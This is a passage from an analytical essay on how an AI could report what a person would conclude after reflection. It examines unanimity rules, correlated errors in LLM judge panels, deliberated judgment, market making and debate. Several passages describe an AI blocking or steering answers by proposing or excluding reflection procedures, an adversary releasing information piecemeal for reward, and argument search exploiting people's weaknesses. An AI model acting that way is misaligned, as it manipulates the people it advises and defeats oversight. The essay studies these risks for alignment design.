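| 7 of 10 | 99% | 1% | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Requiring eight procedures to agree instead of ten seems a good compromise here, since the AI then answers the clear question 93% of the time and still gives no answer on most contested ones. But relaxing the rule brings back two problems that averaging had. One is that adding copies of a procedure can change the result. If seven procedures out of ten end in yes, the answer falls short of an 80% threshold, but an AI that adds five slight variants of one of the seven gets yes from twelve out of fifteen, which meets it.

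The other problem is contradiction, which majority voting produced in the earlier example about a policy to reduce crime. Unanimity prevents this because each version of a person is consistent and accepts every statement that passes. Under a k-of-m rule, a statement passes if at least k of the m versions accept it, so it can have at most m − k rejections. If n statements cannot all be true, every version rejects at least one of them, giving at least m rejections in total. All n statements can therefore pass only if n(m − k) ≥ m. The smallest possible contradiction involves three statements when two of three versions must agree, as in the policy example, and five when eight of ten must agree.

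### Coherence, spread and muddle

Coherent extrapolated volition, the project Muehlhauser and Williamson had in mind, applies a graded version of this rule to the wishes of all humanity. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI predict what people would wish if they were better informed, and act only where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of the ways such predictions can go wrong, and he expects to replace them with better ones. Spread is how unpredictable or random the extrapolated wish is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and it ranges from wishes they would readily agree with once they heard the explanation to wishes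 they would find incomprehensible.

For a question-answering AI, spread corresponds to variation in V(q, s) across procedures, which the unanimity rule detects. The rule can miss muddle, which is a separate problem. For example, a contrarian would conclude no on hearing that an AI predicts yes, and yes on hearing that it predicts no. All procedures might agree about this person, but announcing either prediction would still make it false.

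Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement among people whose extrapolated wishes show little spread or muddle, without strong disagreement from others. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Opposition counts for more than support, so the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends its work or shuts down in a controlled way.

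Requiring more agreement for a yes than for a no makes sense when mistaken action is worse than mistaken inaction, but someone has to decide which option counts as inaction. Suppose a town has a curfew, a positive recommendation requires nine out of ten procedures to agree, and the procedures divide evenly. Neither "keep the curfew" nor "abolish the curfew" passes, so the curfew stays because it is already there. An AI that only answers questions does less harm by staying silent than one that runs the world, but the person who asked must still do something, and silence makes the default outcome more likely.

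Yudkowsky came to doubt his own rules on similar grounds before he had finished the document. He intended the programmers' design only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. If every large change needed near-total agreement, the starting point would be very hard to replace, and he worried about requiring "unrealistic unanimity". He therefore made the rules about coherence optional. He also allows that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with any of them that makes a good place to live. That tolerance may be reasonable when choosing a future for humanity, but it doesn't work for an AI that has to report what a person would conclude, because several acceptable endpoints may mean several incompatible reports.

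### What diverging procedures can still rule out

Procedures that disagree about the best answer may still agree in rejecting others. Suppose ten procedures compare five uses for a person's savings. Six favor a gift to medical research, four favor helping a sister buy a house, and none favors a yacht, a casino or leaving the cash in a drawer. The rule returns "undetermined" for which use is best, but it rejects the last three. An AI that reports only "undetermined" leaves out those three rejections, which are most of what it has found.

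The same reasoning partly helps anyone who thinks their true values are those they would hold after ideal reflection. One course of reflection might make a person a utilitarian and another a Kantian, but both would probably lead them to condemn torturing animals for fun. If nearly all of a person's idealized selves reject something, choosing it would be a mistake by that standard, even if those selves agree on little else. They might also agree that each of their favored outcomes is better than what the person would choose today without further thought. That would be a reason to put off an irreversible decision, even if nobody could tell the person where reflection would lead. People can also agree about procedures. Those who can't settle on a voting system may all reject one under which everybody loses. But this only narrows the list of procedures, and using reflection to choose among the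 rest raises the original problem again.

The trolley experiments illustrate partial agreement. In the usual pattern, a person condemns Push in either order but condemns Switch only after Push. For that person, a rule requiring agreement between the two orders would return "wrong" for Push and "undetermined" for Switch. This result is sensible, but it shows the method's limit. The rule gives a verdict on Push, which was never much in doubt, but not on Switch, where the person could have used help.

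### Betting on convergence

Some people who are unsure whether reflection converges argue that deferring to it is still safe. If all good procedures lead to the same values, someone who clings to their present convictions will miss something important. If the procedures lead to different values, none of those values is better than another, so deferring loses nothing. They conclude that everyone should hold their present values loosely and wait for the outcome of reflection.

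The weak point is the claim that people lose nothing by deferring when procedures diverge. This is true of people who have no settled view, but someone who has spent twenty years working to reduce animal suffering would lose that commitment to the arbitrary result of one procedure among many. By that person's present standards, this is a real loss, of the same kind as missing the shared answer would be if the procedures agreed.

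The disagreement can be put as a sum. Let c be the probability that the procedures converge, G what the person gains from learning the shared answer if they do, and L what the person loses by giving up a conviction if they do not. Deferring is worthwhile when

cG > (1 − c)L.

In the safe-bet argument, L is zero, so any chance of convergence is enough. If L equals G, the probability of convergence has to exceed 50%, and if L is three times G, it has to exceed 75%. How much someone should stake on convergence therefore depends on how settled their values are.

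The unanimity rule gives some protection here, because it returns no verdict for the person to defer to when procedures diverge. If someone's considered view is reported as "undetermined", some courses of reflection would dissolve their current conviction and others would not. A person can know this and reasonably keep the conviction. The report is not by itself a reason to abandon it, though some people may take it as one.

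A compromise is to exempt firm convictions and apply the procedures only to open questions. The procedures will then all agree on the exempted convictions, but only because none was allowed to test them. Feeling certain is also a poor guide to which convictions deserve exemption, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants who felt certain were not detectably less susceptible to order effects.

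### Evidence on whether reflection converges

There is little direct evidence on how far different courses of reflection converge. Much philosophical discussion assumes a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about cases to fit each other until both are stable. The philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun have modeled this method formally. In their model, a simulated agent alternates between choosing a theory that fits its current commitments and revising those commitments to fit the theory. The procedure favors systematic theories and commitments close to the agent's initial ones.

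In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used computer simulations of this model to test whether agents with different starting views end up in agreement. Reflection increased agreement but did not bring all the agents to the same endpoint. If people behaved like this, reflection would allow a unanimity rule to settle more questions, but not all of them. Real people might converge less than the simulated agents because they tire and misread arguments, or more because they discover new facts and arguments as they go.

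Planning cells, which the German sociologist Peter Dienel developed in the 1970s, come closer to repeating a course of reflection with real people. A cell consists of about 25 randomly selected residents who spend several days hearing from experts, discussing a public question in small groups and making recommendations. Organizers usually run several cells on the same question with the same agenda and combine the results in one report. Agreement between cells is some evidence that a recommendation does not depend on who was selected or how one conversation happened to go. But the cells share briefing materials and a sequence of topics, so their agreement is not evidence that a different agenda would have produced the same recommendation. A designer worried about the choice and order of arguments would most need to vary those shared elements.

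### When ten procedures count as one or two

Agreement among procedures is impressive only to the extent that they could have gone wrong separately. A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this. Take m estimates that each have the same variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

An average of n independent estimates would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

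n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Ten procedures count as ten independent ones if the correlation ρ between them is 0, but as only 10/7.3, or about 1.4, if ρ is 0.7. Adding more procedures hardly helps at that correlation, because the effective number n can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43.

The formula measures the precision of an average, so estimating the chance of a false unanimous verdict takes a separate, simple model. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of ten procedures reaches it 90% of the time. On 70% of occasions a common cause gives all ten the same verdict, and on the rest they are independent, so the correlation between any two is 0.7. All ten then agree on the right answer 73% of the time and on the wrong answer 7% of the time. If they were always independent, they would agree on the right answer 35% of the time and on the wrong answer once in ten billion times.

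Correlation among the ten procedures removes most of the unanimity rule's value while making the rule look much better. The share of cases in which the rule gives no verdict falls from 65% to 20%, but when the correlated procedures agree, they are wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single procedure.

### Correlated errors in panels of model judges

Several groups measured such correlations in 2026 in panels of language models that judge facts, inferences or the quality of text. The results concern models, not people who reflect or human panels that judge debates, but they are relevant to any AI that would use models to simulate the procedures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*,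 had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that checked labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, two prompt styles each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
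| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the third row come from competing companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their greater accuracy did not make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues got more independence by adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdicts were right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A designer can increase variety by including worse procedures, but can't tell from the effective number alone whether the added variety is worth the lost accuracy.

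Kohli's results also show how a unanimity rule would have performed. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Majority voting answered every item and was right on 72.0%. Requiring unanimity would have made the answers considerably more reliable but left 68% of the items unanswered. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been much more reliable when unanimous, because they would almost never agree on a wrong answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The models shared a tendency to report contradictions where the human annotators did not.

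"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and some of those items may have had two defensible readings. Kohli also reports an effective number of 5.8 for the human annotators on the same items, so the correlations among the models would be a poor guide to those among people.

In *JuryProbe* (2026), Zhou and Lin directly compared majority and unanimity rules. Three small models judged factual claims without access to any source. Half the claims were true, and half were false because a number had been changed. Moving from majority to unanimity cut the share of false claims that the panel accepted from 43% to 20%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 58% to 27%. The panel's acceptance became no more trustworthy, since 42% of accepted claims were false under either rule. Unanimity helped more with claims in which a name had been changed, where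 the false share of accepted claims fell from about 16% to 8%. The benefit of requiring agreement evidently depends on the kind of mistake the judges tend to make.

Panels can still help despite these problems. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, even though its 21 configurations counted as fewer than three. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), however, majority voting among the best small judges improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

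### One corrupted procedure, or one flaw in all of them

Under strict unanimity, whoever controls a single admissible procedure can block any answer. An accidental fault can also block one. If each of ten procedures has an independent 5% chance of a fault that reverses its verdict, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is faulty. An AI that did not want people to learn what they think about some question could propose an eccentric procedure that still meets the conditions for admission. It could also get the answer it prefers by arguing to exclude procedures that disagree.

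A k-of-m rule tolerates some faults. When all the sound procedures agree, it takes m − k + 1 corrupted procedures to block their answer and k to replace it with the opposite answer. Lowering k therefore makes the answer harder to block but easier to replace. If eight of ten procedures must agree, three corrupted procedures can prevent a verdict and eight can produce a false one. If only six must agree, it takes five to prevent a verdict and six to produce a false one.

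Corruption that affects only some procedures can also be hard to detect statistically. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions got worse. A few corrupted procedures that err in their own way can make a panel look more independent than it was before.

A flaw that all the procedures share is more dangerous, because it leads them to agree instead of leaving the AI without a verdict. The most likely source is the simulated person. Nobody can reflect on the same question from scratch ten times, so the AI will probably run its ten procedures on one model of the person. If that model exaggerates how readily the person gives way to appeals to fairness, for example, it will do so under every procedure. Rerunning the model with different random choices would add little. Yang, Hou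 and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled individual model judges repeatedly and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of different samples on one benchmark. Going from one sample to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

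Reflection procedures can share a flaw even when they are simulated perfectly. Perhaps any reflection long enough to qualify would weaken a person's loyalty to family and friends, simply because loyalty is hard to defend in an argument. Every procedure would then reach the same verdict. The person might see the loss of loyalty as a discovery or as damage, and the agreement among procedures wouldn't help them decide which it was.

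Checking only the cases where procedures disagree will miss all such flaws, as Zhou and Lin point out about panels of judges. Their remedy was to give the three judge models a trusted reference text, after which the models no longer unanimously accepted any false claim. No such text exists for what a person would conclude after reflection. The nearest substitute is to have real people go through some of the procedures and compare their verdicts with the AI's predictions. This can expose a bad simulation but not a fault in the procedures themselves, because the people who go through them will reach the same distorted verdict.

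## Accepting only verdicts that survive every counter-argument

Under the unanimity rule, any admissible procedure can block a verdict, even one that stops too early. Suppose a person hears that the forecast predicts rain, then hears that forecasts are often wrong, and decides that the forecast is no reason to expect rain. They would change their mind again if they heard that forecasts are right more often than wrong. A procedure that includes this last point disagrees with one that ends before it, so the rule returns "undetermined". It does so even though the longer procedure's verdict survived an objection and the shorter one's stands only because the objection went unanswered. This suggests a different criterion, stability, under which a verdict counts as the person's considered view only if no further argument would overturn it.

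### Deliberated judgment

Cailloux and Meinard (2019) make this idea precise in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, the source of the weather example. They write for decision analysts, who advise people facing a choice and want to give recommendations that those people really endorse.

The framework begins with a topic T, the set of propositions on which the person wants to take a stand, and a set S* of all the arguments that bear on it. An argument is anything that can support a proposition or undermine such support. S* can mean the arguments available around the time of the decision or, more ambitiously, every argument anyone could ever raise, including those nobody has thought of yet. Either way, the analyst knows only some of them.

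How the person reacts to an argument depends on their perspective at the time, which includes the other arguments they have in mind and also things like mood. Cailloux and Meinard do not try to describe anyone's perspectives. They use the notion only to allow for a person who judges the same two arguments differently on different occasions. One argument trumps another if, in the person's own eyes, it makes the other ineffective. In symbols,

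- s′ ▷∃ s means that s′ trumps s in at least one perspective;
- s′ ▷∀ s means that s′ trumps s in every perspective.

The main definitions follow from these relations.

- An argument is decisive if no argument in S* trumps it in any perspective.
- A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every perspective.
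- The person's deliberated judgment is the set of all justifiable propositions in T.

Hearing the same arguments in different orders can leave a person with different perspectives, and a decisive argument has to hold up in all of them. Order therefore cannot affect the deliberated judgment, but the person may not have any decisive arguments.

Cailloux and Meinard illustrate the definitions with a ranking, whose topic consists of propositions such as "a ought to rank above b". One argument for this is that a is better on three criteria and b on only one, but the person may think that the argument fails because the criteria are not equally important. A stronger argument is that a is better on every criterion in the analyst's list, but someone could object that the list leaves out fairness, on which a does worse. If the person cares about fairness today, the objection trumps the argument in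 today's perspective, so the argument is not decisive. If they might later stop caring about fairness, the objection does not trump the argument in every perspective, so the objection cannot help to show that the proposition is untenable.

A proposition can therefore be neither justifiable nor untenable. Two incompatible propositions can also both be justifiable, for example when two equally credible forecasts disagree about rain and the person knows nothing else relevant. So even a complete set of decisive arguments may not yield a single answer. Cailloux and Meinard think an adviser should tell the person about such a tie, which is reasonable.

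### Testing a model of someone's judgment

Nobody can observe a person's deliberated judgment directly, because that person would have to take up every possible perspective. An analyst can only ask whether one argument, s′, trumps another, s, and the person answers from their present perspective. A yes shows that s′ trumps s from at least one perspective (s′ ▷∃ s), but it never shows that s′ trumps s from all of them (s′ ▷∀ s).

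Cailloux and Meinard's solution is to build a model of the person's reasoning and try to refute it. The model lists arguments for the propositions it endorses, along with replies to possible objections. It passes their test, which they call operational validity, if it meets three demands:

1. The person agrees that each argument in the model supports the proposition it is meant to support.
2. Whenever the person thinks a counter-argument trumps one of these arguments, the model has a reply that the person agrees trumps the counter-argument.
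3. For every argument in favor of a proposition that the model does not endorse, the model has a counter-argument that the person agrees trumps it.

In the ranking example, the person is choosing between carrots, lettuce and pumpkins for a vegetable patch, and the analyst ranks them by adding their scores on two criteria. Suppose the criteria are taste and ease of growing, and carrots score 6 and 7, lettuce 9 and 2, and pumpkins 5 and 5. The totals are 13, 11 and 10, so the model puts carrots first. The analyst then looks for objections. If the person agrees that taste should count double, the totals become 19, 20 and 15, and lettuce comes first. The analyst must find a reply the person accepts or give up the model. Cailloux and Meinard's analyst begins with a model that has no counter-arguments. That model fails the third demand as soon as the person recognizes any argument for putting lettuce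 above carrots, such as its better taste.

Passing the test guarantees the right result only under certain conditions. Cailloux and Meinard prove that four are enough.

- Answerability: if s′ trumps s in some perspectives but not in others, some argument trumps s′. People therefore do not change their minds about an unanswerable argument because of mood alone.
- Reinstatement: if a decisive argument defeats an objection to s, there is a version of s that does the same work, is immune to that objection and is open to no new ones. In the weather example, this version is "the forecast predicts rain, and although forecasts are often wrong, they are right more often".
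- Bounded width: no argument has infinitely many counter-arguments.
- Bounded length: no chain in which each argument trumps the next goes on forever, which also rules out circles.

When all four hold, every proposition is either justifiable or untenable, at least one model passes the test, and any model that passes gives exactly the person's deliberated judgment. The reasoning works back from the ends of the chains. An argument that nothing trumps is decisive, and any argument it trumps is ruled out. An argument whose opponents have all been ruled out can be combined with the replies to them to make a decisive argument. Because every chain ends, this process eventually sorts all the arguments.

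Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic". Slightly rewording an objection produces another objection, so bounded width is doubtful, and badly phrased arguments can lead people in circles. Their second theorem needs similar conditions only for a smaller set of arguments that covers the topic, meaning that any argument outside the set is either defeated or replaceable by arguments inside it. This makes the test much more practical because the analyst can work through a limited list, but they still have to assume that the list covers the topic, or find evidence that most people reason as if it did. Cailloux and Meinard also suggest treating the conditions as rules that the person agrees to follow, such as not changing their mind because of mood. That would help with answerability, but nobody can promise that an undiscovered argument won't change their mind.

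### Neither answer is stable in the running example

In the example with arguments A, B and C, hearing A once more always raises the person's credence to at least 0.6, and hearing B once more always lowers it to at most 0.4. B therefore defeats any yes, and A defeats any no. In Cailloux and Meinard's terms, A and B trump each other in different perspectives, which is the kind of circle that bounded length excludes. Neither argument is decisive, and neither is C, because B defeats it too. "Yes" and "no" are each neither justifiable nor untenable, and the deliberated judgment is empty.

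Combining the arguments into one speech doesn't help. A speech that presents B and then answers it with A leaves the person at 0.6 or higher, but hearing B again undoes this. If the designer allows each argument only once, the final verdict always stands because no arguments are left to overturn it, but three of the six orders end in yes and three in no. The test finds no stable answer if arguments can be repeated and two incompatible ones if they can't, so it detects the path dependence without removing it.

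*Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (Cailloux, 2023) uses a later definition that deals with order explicitly, by considering the person's choice after every possible sequence of arguments. An argument is decisive for an option if the person chooses that option whenever the argument is among the last two they have heard. Two arguments can't be decisive for different options, since the person would have to choose both options after hearing those two arguments last. This removes the ties that the earlier definition allowed. The running example still has no decisive argument, because the verdict is no after A then B and yes after B then A.

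The later definition has its own weakness, because an argument has to withstand only the one argument that follows it. Suppose five mild objections replace B, each removing 10% of the person's credence. A is now decisive for yes, because it brings credence to at least 0.6 and one objection can't lower that below 0.54. But a person who starts at 0.5 and hears A, then all five objections, ends at 0.47, which is a no. If the five objections are joined into a single argument, A is no longer decisive, so the result depends on how the arguments are counted, as it did with averaging.

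No one can fully check a claim about a particular person's deliberated preference either. Nobody can hear an argument for the first time twice, so an observer sees the person's reactions along only one growing sequence of arguments. Cailloux proves that when there are at least two arguments, such observations cannot verify any theory that lets an observer infer something about an individual's deliberated preference from their reactions, and can at best refute it. An AI that reports a deliberated judgment is therefore making a prediction that has passed some tests, and should say so.

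### Training a predictor against an adversary

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a way to train an AI to find stable verdicts without needing an analyst to list arguments. The simplest version handles yes-or-no questions and uses two models, a predictor and an adversary.

1. The predictor estimates how likely the person is to answer yes at the end of the process.
2. The adversary sees this estimate and writes an argument intended to move it as far as possible in either direction.
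3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final credence.

Training rewards the predictor at each step for matching the person's final credence, and the adversary for how far its latest argument moved the estimate. After training, the designer discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions. Unlike debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers, this process has a single adversary that can argue for either side in any round.

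The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if some event happens. A trader who can influence the event can profit by buying shares and then making the event more likely. If the price doesn't change while such traders are free to act, it presumably already accounts for everything they could do. In market making, the event is the person's final answer, and the traders influence it with arguments. A stable estimate of that answer should therefore match what the person would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

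Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, so that each optimizes only its reward for the current step. A less myopic adversary could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. The same problem undermined Katja Grace's earlier proposal to pay a liar whenever their information changes the listener's mind.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

If some verdict is stable and the adversary can reach it from any starting point, a well-trained predictor should report it. Without such a verdict, the predictor learns something else. In the running example, let x be the person's credence just before the last argument. A would leave them at 0.4x + 0.6 and B at 0.4x. If the predictor's estimate is closer to the first number, the adversary does better with B; if it is closer to the second, the adversary does better with A. The only equilibrium is for the adversary to choose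 between A and B at random with equal chances, while the predictor reports the midpoint,

0.4x + 0.3.

C is never a better choice for the adversary, because it always leaves the person at least as close to the midpoint. The same reasoning applies to earlier rounds, so the opening estimate for a person who starts at 0.5 is exactly 0.5, however many rounds there are. This is the average over paths, which again matches no view the person would end up holding.

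The predictor's estimates can even look stable while the person's verdict is not. In a process of exactly ten rounds, the first argument moves the estimate by less than 0.0001, because the nine arguments that follow will erase nearly all of its effect, while the last argument moves it by 0.3. A designer who watched the early rounds could mistake the nearly constant estimate for a settled verdict.

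A person may also have two stable verdicts. Someone might react to the arguments as before but refuse to consider objections once their credence reaches 0.8 or falls to 0.2. They would reach 0.8 and stay at yes if they heard A first, but reach 0.2 and stay at no if they heard B first. Each run of market making would settle, but the adversary's opening argument would determine the answer. Cailloux and Meinard's test catches this case because it requires a decisive argument to hold up in every perspective, and A and B each fail when the other comes first. Market making misses it because it checks only whether the verdict is stable at the end of one path.

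Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version in which language models played every part. One copy of a model gave a claim, its reasons and a probability, and another copy wrote one-sentence arguments to shift the probability. The process stopped when the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgments. Across five benchmarks, the Qwen models' final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first. The GPT and Llama models improved less on average and became slightly less accurate on one benchmark about justice. Both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models became less accurate on four of the five benchmarks.

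These results suggest that seeing objections often helps a model correct itself, but they provide little evidence about whether human verdicts are stable. The answers came from a model, and Gho and colleagues scored them against benchmark labels. Their stopping rule is also too loose to establish stability. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would count as an equilibrium, even though the answer has changed from no to yes. For the person in the running example, the last three credences would usually be too far apart to count as an equilibrium, and the answer would depend on whether the tenth judgment followed A or B. Gho and colleagues also assumed that the arguing model would act in good faith, and did not test deceptive arguments.

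*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from forecasts to decisions of any kind. Copies of one AI model take turns offering information until none has anything worthwhile to add. The person making the decision then rewards each contribution by how much it improved the decision, judged by everything they now know, minus the contribution's cost.

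Judging statements in hindsight matters because immediate rewards would encourage half-truths. In one of the paper's examples, an event has a probability of 0.1, a striking claim raises the person's estimate to 0.4, and some context brings it down to 0.2. On a logarithmic scoring rule, the claim alone appears to improve the forecast by ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, but with context the apparent improvement is only ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. An AI rewarded immediately would therefore leave out the context. If the reward comes at the end, another copy of the AI can earn a reward by supplying it.

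Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy offers information that no later copy can gain by adding to, and the others stay silent. This stability result assumes that the person updates as a Bayesian, for whom the order of fixed evidence makes no difference, so it is no reassurance about people like the one in the running example.

Even a perfect Bayesian may miss the best answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a choice in which one cheap piece of information correctly favors option 1 and a second cheap piece rebuts it. A third piece would answer the rebuttal, but it costs 100, while choosing correctly is worth only 1. Nobody will pay for the third piece, so no copy offers the first, and the person stays with the worse option. Whether a verdict survives can therefore depend on the cost of defending it as well as its merits. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh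 hope for a future proof that the loss can't exceed some measure of this cost.

### Unanswerable but unsound

An argument can be unsound even if no counter-argument would change a particular person's mind about it. Suppose a juror learns that a suspect's DNA profile matches the crime scene and that only one person in a million has this profile. The juror concludes that the odds of guilt are a million to one. This is a fallacy, because about 60 people in a country of 60 million would match, and without other evidence the suspect is just one of them. If no explanation of this reply would convince the juror, the fallacious argument may be decisive for them. An argument is also decisive in this sense if it persuades people to ignore all further arguments, for example by convincing them that every critic is corrupt.

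Cailloux and Meinard accept this consequence because they mean a deliberated judgment to be the person's own, not the result of an outside standard. That is reasonable when an adviser offers arguments in good faith, but riskier when an AI searches for arguments that move people, because the search is likely to find whatever weaknesses those people have. Hubinger acknowledges that market making could settle on a false answer if the person finds false arguments more convincing than true ones.

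In *What is legitimate Decision Support?* (2022), Meinard and Tsoukiàs address a similar problem. If a recommendation were legitimate whenever it convinced people, the most manipulative adviser would be the most legitimate. They therefore also require the adviser to seek out as many and as varied counter-arguments as possible, including from outsiders and people the process has marginalized. They reason that misleading arguments usually work by omitting inconvenient facts, so a wide search for objections will tend to expose them. Because possible objections are endless, they regard every justification as provisional.

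This protects well against omissions, but the juror has heard the missing fact and hasn't changed their verdict. Hubinger's own safeguard has a similar limit. It lets the adversary expose a deliberate lie by questioning a saved copy of its earlier self and inspecting how that copy produced its argument. This doesn't help when the model itself believes a fallacy, or when the person reliably misunderstands a true statement. The verdict is stable in all these cases, but stability alone doesn't show whether it came from insight or manipulation. A designer could replace the juror with an idealized version who understands probability, but the verdict would then depend on which errors the designer chose to correct.

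## Opposed advocates as a game with a single value

In the running example, no verdict survives every objection, because A and B keep overturning each other. A debate still produces a winner, because its rules fix each side's number of turns and who speaks last. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debates with each other on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. The proposal also suggests a path-independent target, which is the result when both sides play as well as possible. Any one debate follows a single path, but this result depends only on the judge and the rules.

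### The rules of a debate

In the basic version, two AI systems see the same question and then proceed as follows.

1. Each system states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

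The two systems can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, so they are equally capable. Nobody assigns them sides, and they may give the same answer. After training, the designer can skip the debate and take the answer from step 1, because training has favored answers that hold up against an opponent's attacks.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because Bob had already shown that Alaska was not the best choice. The judge sees only one line of argument out of a huge number, but two strong opponents chose it, so it is evidence about the rest.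 Similarly, an amateur can see who won a professional game of Go without being able to evaluate any of the moves.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter. They also prove a result about idealized debates. If H is the judge's verdict and there are only two statements, x and then y, perfect play gives yes exactly when

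there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". With perfect players and a suitable judge who can do only quick calculations, debates of moderate length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500, which commits her to a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob names the wrong half, Alice divides it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

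### Working out the value

The value of a game is its result when both sides play as well as possible. If the players take turns and can see every earlier move, anyone who knows how the judge will respond can find the value by working backward from the last turn. Suppose that one advocate wants the judge's final credence in yes to be as high as possible and the other wants it to be as low as possible. If each speaks once, the value is

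- max over a of min over b of V(q, a then b), if yes speaks first;
- min over b of max over a of V(q, b then a), if no speaks first,

where a is the argument for yes and b is the argument for no.

In the running example, the advocate for yes can use A or C, the advocate for no has only B, and the judge's credence starts at 0.5. If yes speaks first, A raises the credence to 0.80 and B then lowers it to 0.32, while C raises it to 0.60 and B then lowers it to 0.24. The advocate for yes chooses A, so the value is 0.32. If no speaks first, B lowers the credence to 0.20. A would then raise it to 0.68 and C only to 0.36, so the advocate for yes again chooses A, and the value is 0.68.

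Each number is a path-independent target for its own set of rules. A badly played debate might end at 0.24 without changing the value, just as a blunder in chess doesn't change which side could have won. With averaging over orders, repeating B could turn a yes into a no. The value avoids this weakness when each side speaks once, because an advocate for no who has ten copies of B can still use only one. In longer debates a copy can matter, since it gives a side something to say on an extra turn.

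But the game's value depends heavily on the rules. The advocate who speaks last wins, whether arguing for yes or no. This is also a problem for training, because if the system that speaks first loses whichever answer it gives, its reward gives it no reason to prefer either answer.

### Changing who speaks when

The last speaker can have two advantages. One is strategic, because the last speaker has heard the opponent's case and can choose a reply to it. The other comes from the judge, who may give more weight to whatever they heard most recently. Only the second advantage matters in the running example, since A is the best choice for yes whatever the opponent does. Different rules give these values:

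| Rules | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, then no | 0.320 | no |
| No, then yes | 0.680 | yes |
| Yes, no, yes, without repeating an argument | 0.696 | yes |
| Two turns each, yes first, repeats allowed | 0.291 | no |
| Two turns each, no first, repeats allowed | 0.709 | yes |
| Both one-turn orders, separate judges, averaged | 0.500 | tie |

Irving and colleagues expected that speaking first or second might be an advantage, and in their small test with images of digits, an honest player who moved second had a slight one. They suggest three remedies. The first is simultaneous turns, in which each side makes its statement before seeing the other's for that turn. This removes the strategic advantage, but the judge still has to read one statement before the other. In the example, the advocates would choose A and B as before, and the reading order would decide the winner. If a coin toss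 decides the reading order, the expected credence is 0.50. Simultaneous play may also leave neither side with a single best statement. The game still has a value, as John von Neumann proved in 1928 for all finite two-player zero-sum games, but the advocates may have to choose statements at random to reach it.

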